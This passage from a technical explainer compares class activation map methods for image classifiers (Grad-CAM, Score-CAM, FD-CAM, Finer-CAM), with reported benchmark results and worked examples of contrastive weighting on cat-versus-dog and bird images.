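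The results depend heavily on the network and dataset. For VGG16 on photographs of cars, the new head reduced Grad-CAM's average drop from 56.10% to 9.96%, but raised the original CAM method's average drop from 31.45% to 43.58%. On birds, it made Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM worse by 2.87 and 4.39 points. Oh and Noh nevertheless write that the method improves these measures "without exception or trade-offs".

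They also measured the share of ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly and in which a box drawn from the Grad-CAM map located the object. This share rose from 37.04% to 44.68% with VGG16 but fell from 41.14% to 40.34% with ResNet-50. All the methods tested used gradients or learned weights, so the results don't show whether the new head would help score-change weights.

### Contrast with score-change weights

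Score-change weights can use a contrastive target without extra runs of the network, because each run already produces the logits of all classes. In the three-channel network, the logit of "cat" minus that of "dog" is −5. Removing the dog's face raises this difference to 3, removing the cat's face lowers it to −8, and removing fur leaves it at −5. The weights are therefore −8 for the dog's face, 3 for the cat's face and 0 for fur, so only the cat's face has a positive weight (own calculation).

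Here, a contrastive removal weight can replace a hybrid without using any gradients, as long as it keeps its sign. FD-CAM's min-max normalisation would turn the three weights into 0, 1 and 0.73, which would bring fur back into the map (own calculation).

Zhang and colleagues tried such a combination with Score-CAM. Their weight is

w_k^(c,d) = f^c(X ⊙ H^k) − γ f^d(X ⊙ H^k) − f^c(X_b)

The formula subtracts the baseline score for class c but does not correct for the baseline score of class d. This omission shifts every weight by the same amount, which adds a multiple of the unweighted sum of all channels to the map, much as FD-CAM's offset does (own calculation).

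The contrast usually improved Score-CAM, but not enough to replace gradients. Zhang and colleagues tested it on five datasets with two networks, CLIP and DINOv2. In nine of the ten combinations, contrastive Score-CAM did worse than even plain Grad-CAM, with a lower relative drop at 5%. It did better at localisation, with the highest share of saliency inside the bounding box on CUB-200 with CLIP.

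These results may not carry over to VGG16 or to Ablation-CAM, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. They also did not test a hybrid such as FD-CAM. A direct test would compare FD-CAM with a contrastive Ablation-CAM on the same VOC2007 images, using both the pointing game and the overall score. If the contrastive version matched FD-CAM, the gradient weights would be unnecessary.

### "Why a cat?" and "why a cat rather than a dog?"

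A contrastive map shows which features favor one class over another, while an ordinary map shows which features contribute to a single class's score. In the three-channel network, fur adds 1 point to the "cat" logit, so it helps explain that score, but it does not explain why the network would choose "cat" over "dog". If the alternative is "airliner", the contrastive map should include fur, because fur does not contribute to the "airliner" logit (own calculation).

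An example in the Finer-CAM paper shows how much the choice of comparison class matters. For a photograph of an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, plain Grad-CAM highlights the neck and chest. The contrasts with three similar species highlight the wing, the head and the back respectively. All three maps can be correct, but none fully explains the siskin's score. Finer-CAM averages them by default, which gives a broader map that no longer reflects a single comparison. The strength γ = 0.6 is also a compromise, which Zhang and colleagues chose by comparing results on Birds-525.

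The contrast can also hide a mistake in the network. In one photograph, Grad-CAM marked the beach behind a bird, while Finer-CAM marked mostly the bird. Zhang and colleagues count this as suppressing noise, and note that it happens when the compared classes share a similar background. But if the network uses the beach to recognise both species, the beach is a real part of each species' score. Someone checking whether the network relies on backgrounds would need the ordinary map.
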